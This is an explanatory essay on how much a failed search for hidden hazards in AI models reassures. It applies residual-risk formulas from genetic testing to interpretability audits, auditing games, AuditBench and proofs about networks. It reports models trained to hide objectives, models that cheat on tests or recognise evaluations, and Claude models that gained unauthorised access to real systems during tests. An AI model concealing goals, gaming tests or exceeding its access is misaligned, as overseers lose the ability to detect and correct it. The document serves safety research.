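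In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) defends his Google DeepMind team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to narrower work on safety problems where researchers can measure progress with today's models. He cites steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 in which a simple method worked better than complex ones.

Those experiments also show that a single well-supported presence or intervention claim can seriously weaken a case for safety, even if it comes from a small part of the model. Before them, a developer could have cited zero misaligned actions in 100 scenarios as evidence that the model was safe. Suppressing evaluation awareness raised the number to 8 or 9, which made the original result weaker evidence about real use. The researchers discovered this without understanding most of the model.

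Narrow claims are much less useful for reassurance. A developer can reasonably say that a probe catches 95% of harmful requests of a certain kind, and can release a model with that probe as one of its safeguards. A second detector may help, but not necessarily by much. Two detectors that each miss 5% of harmful requests will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same requests. Neither detector provides much evidence about a hazard it was not built to find.

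## How far to discount a claim that a hazard is absent

If a developer searches only 30% of a model's computation, as in Barez and colleagues' example, and finds no hazard, the search doesn't show that the whole model is free of it. The developer therefore has to discount any claim that the hazard is absent.

Barez and colleagues give a second example, in which the choice of features is a problem as well as low coverage. After a model's safety training, a team picks the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour. It finds that none of them contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-sounding descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team didn't examine those.

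Genetic testing also raises the question of how much a failed search is worth, and there a short formula gives the answer.

### What a negative genetic test leaves

Carriers of a recessive disease have one altered copy of the gene behind it and are usually healthy, but two carriers can have a child with the disease. A carrier test that checks only for a list of known variants will miss anyone whose variant isn't on the list.

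Suppose that 1 person in 25 is a carrier and the test detects 90% of carriers. Among 1,000 people there are 40 carriers, of whom the test finds 36 and misses 4. The 960 people who aren't carriers also test negative. So 4 of the 964 people with a negative result are carriers, or 1 in 241.

The same calculation works for any search. If *p* is the probability that a hazard is present before the search and *d* is the detection rate, the residual risk after finding nothing is

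*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The numerator is the probability that the hazard is present and the search misses it. The denominator is the probability that the search finds nothing, assuming it never raises a false alarm.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a mechanism for deception. If a search had a 25% chance of finding such a mechanism when present, finding nothing would lower the risk to 7.7%, while a search with an 80% chance would lower it to 2.2%.

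A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a hazard by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection rate. A detection rate of 80% therefore cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were. To lower a risk estimate from 10% to 0.1%, a developer would need a detection rate of about 99.1%.

The same negative result can leave different people with very different risks. A healthy person whose brother or sister has the disease has a two-in-three chance of being a carrier. After a negative result on the test that detects 90% of carriers, the chance is still one in six. Similarly, a search that finds no hazard in a model should reassure people less if the developer's previous model turned out to sabotage code.

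Geneticists can estimate how common carriers are by testing many people. Nobody has a comparable count of AI models with hidden mechanisms for deception, so people will disagree about *p*. If a search with a detection rate of 80% finds nothing, someone who starts at 1% should end at 0.2%, and someone who starts at 50% should end at about 17%. A developer can't settle that disagreement with a search, but it can provide evidence about *d*, which everyone needs to update their estimate.

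### Looking in the right place and recognising the hazard

Coverage is not the detection rate. To find a hazard, researchers have to look at the part of the model that contains it and also recognise it when they see it, so

*d* = (chance that the hazard lies in the covered part) × (chance of recognising it there).

If coverage is 80% and hazards are equally likely to be anywhere, the first factor is 80%. If researchers would recognise half of the hazards they looked at, *d* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the 10% risk falls only to 6.3%.

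From that position, extending coverage to the whole model would lower the risk to 5.3%, whereas learning to recognise every hazard in the part already covered would lower it to 2.2%. A team in this situation should test labels before building a larger dictionary. Coverage is easier to report, though, because measuring it doesn't require knowing what a hazard looks like.

Researchers may also have covered less than they think. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism absent from a replacement model may still exist in the original. Suppose the replacement has a 90% chance of reproducing any hazardous mechanism that lies in the covered part. The detection rate in the example then drops from 40% to 36%, and the residual risk rises to 6.6%.

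### Hazards outside the covered part

So far the calculations have assumed that 80% coverage gives an 80% chance of covering the hazard. This would be true if researchers covered a random 80% of the model, but they cover the parts their tools handle well.

Suppose that the uncovered part is *k* times as likely, per unit of computation, to contain the hazard. With coverage *c*, the chance that the hazard lies in the covered part is

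*c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*)).

If *c* is 80% and *k* is 4, this comes to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 50%. If researchers recognise every hazard they look at, *d* is also 50%, and finding none lowers a 10% risk to 5.3%. If they recognise only half, *d* is 25% and the residual risk is 7.7%. Treating the 80% coverage as the detection rate would give a residual risk of 2.2%, which is too low.

| Coverage | Chance that the hazard is covered, *k* = ¼ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 20 |
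|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 96% | 83% |

Two observations suggest that *k* is above 1. Autoencoders tend to leave out rarely used mechanisms, and error nodes dominated the attribution graph for the scrambled request for password-stealing software. If models learned to hide information from interpretability tools, *k* could be very large.

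But *k* can also be far below 1 if researchers know where to look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of both, from a search of transcripts rather than of a model's internals. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

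Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had covered only 0.03% of the transcripts in the second, but three of the four known incidents. Judged by that percentage alone, it would have looked almost useless. But Anthropic had tried to include every relevant transcript in the first search and had still left some out, so a claim of full coverage would have been wrong.

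The large search found all four known incidents again, which is also a little evidence that it can recognise such incidents. But a search that recognised only 47% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

### Measuring detection by planting hazards

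To measure a detection rate properly, researchers need hazards they know are present, and one solution is to plant them. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they simulated a trait with a known heritability to see how much of it GREML would recover. With AI, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025, with four teams looking for a model's hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model was first trained on documents describing some 50 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, and then to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports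 that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

Three of the four teams detected the hazard, a rate of 75%, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If a model has a 10% prior risk and an audit finds nothing, the residual risk could therefore be anywhere from 8.3% to 0.1%. All the teams examined the same model, so their results concern only one hazard.

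The replication suggests that a technique's success rate can change a lot even when the hazard stays the same. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the objective in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with slightly different training. In the original game, one technique, having the model continue a text about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts. In the replication, it almost never worked once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

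In the replicated model, one of the 20 autoencoder features most active at the start of the assistant's turn was also active when the model exploited several of the biases. But in ordinary conversations with the original Llama model, that feature responded mainly to technical content, including chemistry terms. An auditor who relied on a label based on those conversations could easily have overlooked it. The researchers, who knew what they had planted, say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know this.

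AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game many times. It consists of 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model received weaker training against confessing and the other received stronger training.

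The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The residual risks below are calculated by applying the formula to their results, again with a prior of 10%.

| Search | Detection rate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
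| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The best tool had another AI write a variety of texts for the model to continue outside the chat format, and did not examine the model's internals. Tools that read or changed those internals raised the agent's average detection rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

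An extra tool can lower the detection rate by sending the agent after false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered the models towards honesty, detection fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

AuditBench also has examples of the agent recognising a hazard and of it missing one. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government. Other models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder turned up features for the format of programming problems, so there was evidence in the covered part, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed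 the cheating.

### How far to trust a measured detection rate

Planted hazards may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training, in which a model learns one specific behaviour, changes a small and interpretable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that emerges gradually throughout training might be more spread out. The auditors in these games also know that there is something to find, and the designers of the planted behaviours could describe each one in a sentence, whereas a natural hazard might not have been described by anyone yet.

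Some natural hazards might be easier to find than planted ones, because the AuditBench models had extra training not to confess and a natural flaw might come with no attempt at concealment. But the hazards that worry people most are the ones a model would conceal, and for those it seems sensible to treat a detection rate from planted hazards as an upper limit. If the best AuditBench tool found natural hazards half as often as planted ones, its detection rate would be 29%, and a search that found nothing would lower a 10% risk only to 7.3%.

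Allowing ten guesses also inflates the published rates. The agent has to guess even if it finds nothing suspicious, so it would presumably make ten guesses about a harmless model too. A real developer wouldn't know whether any of the guesses was right and would have to investigate every one. If that investigation confirmed a correct guess 80% of the time, the best tool's detection rate would drop from 58% to 46%.

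Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well. The rates in the table are therefore not a limit on what audits can achieve. Their main use is to show how much *d* varies with the hazard and with how the model acquired it.

This variation means that running the same audit again may add little. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the hazard, 16 runs would find it 99.9% of the time. But the agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. If half of all hazards were easy, with a 70% chance of detection per run, and half were hard, with a 1% chance, the average would still be 35.5%. But 16 runs would find only 57% of the hazards, and almost all the rest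 would be hard ones.

Researchers would also have to plant many hazards to establish a high detection rate. By the 3 / *n* rule for tests without a failure, they would need to plant about 300 different hazards and find all of them to support a rate of 99%. An agent that found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours every time would support a rate of only about 81%, and even that assumes the 14 are a random sample of the hazards that matter, which they aren't.

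### Can any search show absence?

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can provide high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, for AI systems far more capable than people. He used to think that interpretability could. One reason for his doubt is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed one, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

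The formula partly answers the question by showing that no coverage figure is enough without evidence about recognition. If researchers recognise 90% of the hazards they look at, even complete coverage reduces a 10% risk only to 1.1%. If recognition is perfect but *k* is 4, a detection rate of 99.9% requires coverage of about 99.98%.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful. He suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically and characterise what dangerous knowledge a model has. The argument for looking inside is that a deceptive model can easily produce reassuring answers, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. In his post, Nanda finds this argument compelling but objects that it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.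 His objection is persuasive for current methods, since the tools in AuditBench that look inside models did worse than the best ones that don't.

One commenter on the post suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. They would then not have to show that the other 0.1%, which might contain a mechanism for deception, was harmless. Whether this works depends on what "understood" means. Someone points out in reply that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry a great deal of information in the exact strengths of its features, including information that nobody has noticed. A reconstruction that copies 99.9% of a model's activity could therefore copy the deception as well. The same person also worries that a long tail of small rules, each of which makes sense alone, could produce something unexpected in combination.

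Nanda makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems work on the problem as researchers, since they could inspect every feature in detail. That future is closer now than when he wrote. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI has made AI research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. More labour would help with coverage, but it would help less with recognition if the AI systems inspecting the features shared the same blind spots or had reasons of their own to overlook something.

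Few people conclude from this that interpretability is useless. Nanda said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers need "a portfolio of different things" to gain confidence that AI systems are safe. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one part of a strategy with several layers of defence.

A second detection method helps only if it finds hazards that the first misses. Suppose that a behavioural audit detects 58% of hazards and an interpretability method detects 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.42 × 0.6 ≈ 25% of hazards, and a 10% risk that a hazard is present falls to 2.7% when neither method finds one. If the interpretability method finds only hazards that the audit also finds, the risk falls only to 4.5%, the same as with the audit alone. An interpretability method with a mediocre detection rate could therefore reduce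 the risk more than a second behavioural audit with a good one, provided that it misses different hazards from the first audit. Researchers could measure this overlap by planting hazards and counting how many both methods miss.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure to argue that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely" in its models. Four narrower claims support this. The first three rely, respectively, on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, and the particular training that the models received. These are mostly arguments for a low *p*. The fourth relies on the alignment assessment, which is a search, so its strength depends on *d*. This structure is better than a single claim that researchers looked and found nothing. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may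 recognise tests more often than it believes, which would lower *d*.

### How Anthropic words its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's overall conclusions about its recent models are claims about the level of risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. That is the right direction to move after learning that earlier checks had missed something. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is also rated "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating.

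The findings about Mythos 5.2's internals come from an AI investigator that uses interpretability tools to review transcripts of behavioural tests. A second AI system then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for internal states such as evaluation awareness. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale from the system card. The lowest score, 1, is for a state that is "absent from the readouts". Transcripts get between 2 and 5 if the signs of the state are faint, or if it appears without any link to the model's actions. A score of 6 or more requires readouts that tie the state to a particular choice.

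"Absent from the readouts" is careful wording because it describes only what the instrument registered, not the rest of the model. Readers could still lose this distinction in the summary figure. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The other 57% include any transcript in which the model was aware of being tested but the readouts didn't link this to a choice, so a score below 6 doesn't show that the model was unaware.

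The positive finding is worded more strongly than the negative one. The system card defines the evaluation-awareness score as covering cases where the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". That is a claim about cause and effect, but the score rests on an AI system's reading of the transcript and the readouts. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would give stronger evidence. cheema complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

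Even a score of 1 is hard to interpret without a detection rate. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in half of the transcripts, and the readouts detected this 70% of the time. By the formula, the model would have recognised the test in 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23% of the transcripts where the readouts showed nothing.

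## Bounding what the unexplained part can do

To calculate a residual risk, a developer needs a detection rate, which is hard to measure, and a starting probability, which people disagree about. The developer could try to avoid needing either by working out how much a model's behaviour could be changed by its unexplained part. If that part could never turn a safe answer into a harmful one, nobody would need to know what it contained.

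Any limit on what the unexplained parts can do depends on an assumption about them. Researchers can assume the worst, which gives a proof, though often a useless one. They can instead assume that the parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection, which gives much more useful numbers that may be wrong.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of very small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of these models, which gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

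The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies what it attends to into the output. This explanation leaves out some small contributions, such as those from the order of the numbers, which seem to do nothing useful.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and count the correct answers. It needs no explanation of how the model works, but it is feasible only because the model is tiny.

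An explanation shortens the proof because checking a few cases then covers many. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that a model must be right about 50, 12, 31, 7 if it is right about certain simpler inputs, made from 50 (the largest number), 7 (the last) and either 12 or 31. The proof then only has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. For any part of the model left unexplained, the proof uses a "pessimal ablation", which replaces that part with the value that would hurt accuracy most, instead of zero or its average.

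| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify a minor path, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a crude bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The proved accuracy falls because the shorter proofs use worst-case bounds for more of the computation. The last two rows use the same simplification and differ only in the method used to bound its error.

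Much of the loss comes from combinations that can't happen. For example, one part of the model might do the most damage when the last number is 3, and another when the last number is 60. No input ends in both, but a proof that handles the two parts separately has to allow for both kinds of damage at once. The researchers reduced this loss by moving most of the last number's effect into one part. Without that step, the proof based on the full explanation would have guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9%.

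Better explanations give better proofs. When the team compared proofs of the same length, models whose attention matched the explanation more closely tended to get higher guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a mechanism, whatever method produced them.

### Why small errors can make a proof empty

In these models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the actual error in the product was small. But the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything.

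The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose that a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of *K*, and that the explanation of the layer adds a new error of *e*. Then

error after the layer ≤ *K* × (error before the layer) + *e*.

If *K* is 2 and *e* is 0.01, the bound reaches 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty. If typical activity has a size of 1, even the ten-layer bound is useless. Real errors would hardly ever point in the most damaging direction at every layer, but a proof has to cover that case unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation.

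*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies this inequality to language models that write simple stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. The researchers wanted to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activity of many layers. The resulting bound was vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer.

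Interactions between features caused part of the error. The proof treats each neuron as responding to one dominant feature and assumes the worst case for the others. In an ordinary crosscoder, however, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the features' total contribution to a neuron. When the researchers penalised the other contributions during training, its share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. An explanation can therefore become easier to use in a proof without covering more of the model's activity.

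In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound only the largest error that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can make at one layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. There are too many combinations of synonyms to check one by one, so they enclose them all in a continuous region and bound the error everywhere in it. In GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers. They also found specific points in the region where the errors were large, so the result was not just due to a weakness of the proof method.

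Retraining one autoencoder for this purpose cut the proved bound by about 90%. The researchers could still guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence. Part of the reason is GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. An auditor who reads a prompt's top features could therefore reach a different conclusion about a paraphrase of it.

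Ladner and Althoff's experiments include models with up to about two billion parameters, but they verify one layer at a time because the tools can't yet handle a whole model. They also build the region for each layer from activity at that layer, without calculating how the synonyms affect the earlier layers. The guarantees therefore don't combine into one that covers the whole model from prompt to output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that circuits agree with the full model across continuous ranges of inputs, but for image models.

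Useful proofs based on mechanistic explanations of whole networks still seem to be limited to single-layer toy models, such as those that pick the largest of four numbers. A developer who wanted to prove that a commercial model contains no mechanism for deception would also have to define deception mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Assuming that the unexplained parts are unrelated

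Jacob Hilton argued in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Proofs have to bound every interaction between parts, including accidental ones, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. He proposed heuristic explanations instead, in which researchers make an estimate by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and revise it when they find more.

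People already reason this way about the digits of π. If the digits behave as if random, about a tenth should be zeros. This estimate is sensible even without a proof, and anyone who found a pattern in the digits would revise it. For the models that pick the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

The advantage for safety could be large. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together with probability 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ samples to measure directly, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But multiplying the separate estimates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always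 occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Hilton also proposed a way to score these explanations, called surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a coin toss carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left after it.

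The first term counts every fact about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation, and a lower total is better.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

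The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying that it is an OR gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits.

The rest of the explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so the last gate outputs "this or its opposite", which is always true. To show this, someone has to notice 22 matches in how the gates are arranged, 15 for the NOT gates and seven for the AND and OR gates. Each match counts as one bit.

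| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The last gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row includes 16 of the 23 facts needed for a full explanation, but its total is barely lower than the total with one fact. Most of the reduction comes only when the last seven are added. Likewise, a developer who has explained 70% of a mechanism may be much less than 70% of the way to predicting what it does.

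The number of bits counted depends on what the network could have been instead. The OR gate counts for one bit if AND was the only alternative, but would count for two if there were four equally likely kinds of gate. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Hilton accepts that the choice of alternatives is somewhat arbitrary and makes the method hard to define precisely. There is no agreed list of alternatives for a language model.

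### What the method has explained so far

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies surprise accounting to trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has ten parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. The researchers derived this error rate from the parameters. Their explanation totalled about 40 bits, 22 of them from noticing that two pairs of quantities were almost exactly equal. They think training had to select for roughly this much precision, so they regard the network as fully understood.

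They believe that they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters too. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of the neurons approximately compute, such as the largest number so far, and used the same idea to build a better network by hand. But most of the other neurons had dense connections that they couldn't untangle, and what they knew about some of the neurons wasn't enough to give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

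The Center has had more success with random networks, where the assumption that the weights are unrelated is true by construction. In the work described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over sampling shrank with depth. For networks 256 neurons wide, the method was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, but with eight, its most detailed version did worse. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd have since launched a contest to improve on these results, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest uses random networks because AIcrowd says doing the same for trained ones is "remarkably hard".

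### One hundred small errors

A toy example shows how much depends on the choice of assumption. Suppose an explanation predicts a score for each answer a model gives, and an answer is harmful if its true score is above a danger level. The true score differs from the predicted score by the sum of 100 errors the explanation leaves, each between −0.01 and 0.01. One answer's predicted score is 0.5 below the danger level.

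In the worst case, every error is 0.01 and the total is 1.0, so the developer can't rule out harm. If the errors are instead independent and spread evenly over their range, each has a variance of 0.02² / 12 ≈ 0.000033. The variances of independent errors add, so the total has a variance of 0.0033 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. A total error of 0.5 would be almost impossible.

Between these two cases, if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + 99ρ times what it would be with independent errors.

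| Assumption about the errors | Typical size of the total | Probability that it exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.06 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 0.19 | about 0.4% |
| All equal | 0.58 | 25% |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 100% |

(The 0.4% assumes that the total roughly follows a normal distribution.)

A correlation of 0.1 is so weak that someone looking at two of the errors might not notice it, but it raises the risk from negligible to about one answer in 230. Population structure causes the same problem in genetics, where slight correlations with region can add up across a thousand alleles.

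A developer can test for ordinary correlations by measuring the total error on many prompts. A standard deviation of 0.19, rather than the 0.06 expected from independent errors, would show that the errors are correlated. But this test would miss a rare trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose that one prompt in a million mentions that year, and that all 100 errors equal 0.01 on those prompts but are independent on the rest. The correlation between any two errors would be about 0.000003, too small to notice, yet the total error would reach 1.0 whenever the trigger appeared.

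### When each assumption is reasonable

Assuming the worst makes sense when someone may be looking for inputs that cause harm, for example to get past a model's safeguards, or when the worst case is small enough to accept. If the toy explanation had left only 20 errors, they could total at most 0.2, and the answer would be safe however the errors were related. But an attacker can choose only the text, not each error separately, so the worst total that any real prompt could produce may be well below the proved limit.

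Assuming independence is most convincing when some process has randomized the quantities involved. In genetics, the shuffling of DNA between parent and child does this, and sibling regression relies on it. In networks, drawing the weights at random does the same. Training does not, so the main objection to both approaches is that a trained network's residual is neither adversarial nor random.

Training normally doesn't search for the most harmful errors, so the worst case is usually much too pessimistic. But training does shape the weights together, so we have no general reason to expect the errors to be independent. Some evidence suggests that they aren't, since researchers can partly predict a sparse autoencoder's error from the activity it reconstructs. Dependence can also make the total error smaller than independence implies, because errors may cancel if later components compensate for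 earlier ones, as they often do after an ablation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts much of this objection. It points out that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature in that way. So an independence assumption that is safe for data about the world may be unsafe for a model's internals.

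The Center starts by assuming independence, then looks for structure that contradicts it. Its researchers expect that whenever a network behaves in a way that the simple estimate makes very unlikely, there is a reason that someone could in principle describe. Finding that reason in a finished network may be impossible in practice, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The Center therefore wants to record structure as training creates it. *Competing with sampling* suggests that this might take as much computing power as the training itself, which would be reasonable if it prevented a catastrophe. The Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

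Even a good record of training might omit the most important facts. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi objects that an explanation has limited space, so something must determine which facts go in. Training solves a similar problem when it fits useful knowledge into a model, but it doesn't necessarily remove scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A method that learns explanations would have to include any scheming reliably, even if scheming contributed little to the model's performance on ordinary text. This is a serious difficulty because a short explanation of why a model usually behaves well can leave out the circumstances in which it wouldn't.

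In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. For now, he writes, nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems, so researchers have to run the model and count.

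## Accounting practices to adopt from genetics

Nobody can yet put a useful limit on what the unexplained part of a commercial model might do, but developers can at least describe that part accurately. Geneticists have had almost two decades of practice at describing what they can't explain. The table lists the practices that helped them most, with an assessment of whether each one suits a model.

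| Practice | Problem it reduced in genetics | What it needs for a model | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each gap separately | One gap with many possible causes | Separate figures for reconstruction and for tested labels | Yes |
| State the measure and the total | Percentages that nobody could compare | All the baselines behind each percentage | Yes |
| Estimate the total before finding its parts | Doubt about whether larger studies would help | Labelled examples of the hazard | For known hazards |
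| Give standard errors and test on fresh data | Chance findings that looked large | New prompts for each final estimate | Yes |
| Compare methods with different biases | Inflated estimates | Methods that don't share the same tools | Yes |
| Test where the result will be used | Scores that failed in other populations | Prompts from real use | Yes, after every update |
| Divide the residual by type | Uncertainty about which instrument to build next | A list of what each tool can't detect | Yes |
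| Report a detection rate with every negative result | False reassurance | Planted hazards | Yes |

### How the same finding can be 1% or 18%

Geneticists have described the same discovery with very different percentages. *The contribution of genetic variants to disease depends on the ruler* (Witte, Visscher and Wray, 2014) gives the example of variants in the gene *NOD2*. From the same results, researchers had reported that these variants explain 1–2% of the heritability of Crohn's disease, that they explain 5.1% of the genetic risk, and that their population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had the risk variants, is 18.2%.

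The attributable fraction can make almost any set of discoveries look complete, because nearly everyone carries at least some common risk alleles. For four diseases, Witte and colleagues calculated that the variants known at the time had a combined attributable fraction above 90%, although they explained only about 3–18% of heritability.

A developer would have the same problem if it reported the share of outputs that involve a feature it understands. Suppose it understands 30 features, each active in a random 10% of outputs. At least one will be active in 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% of outputs, even if the developer knows almost nothing else about how the model produced them.

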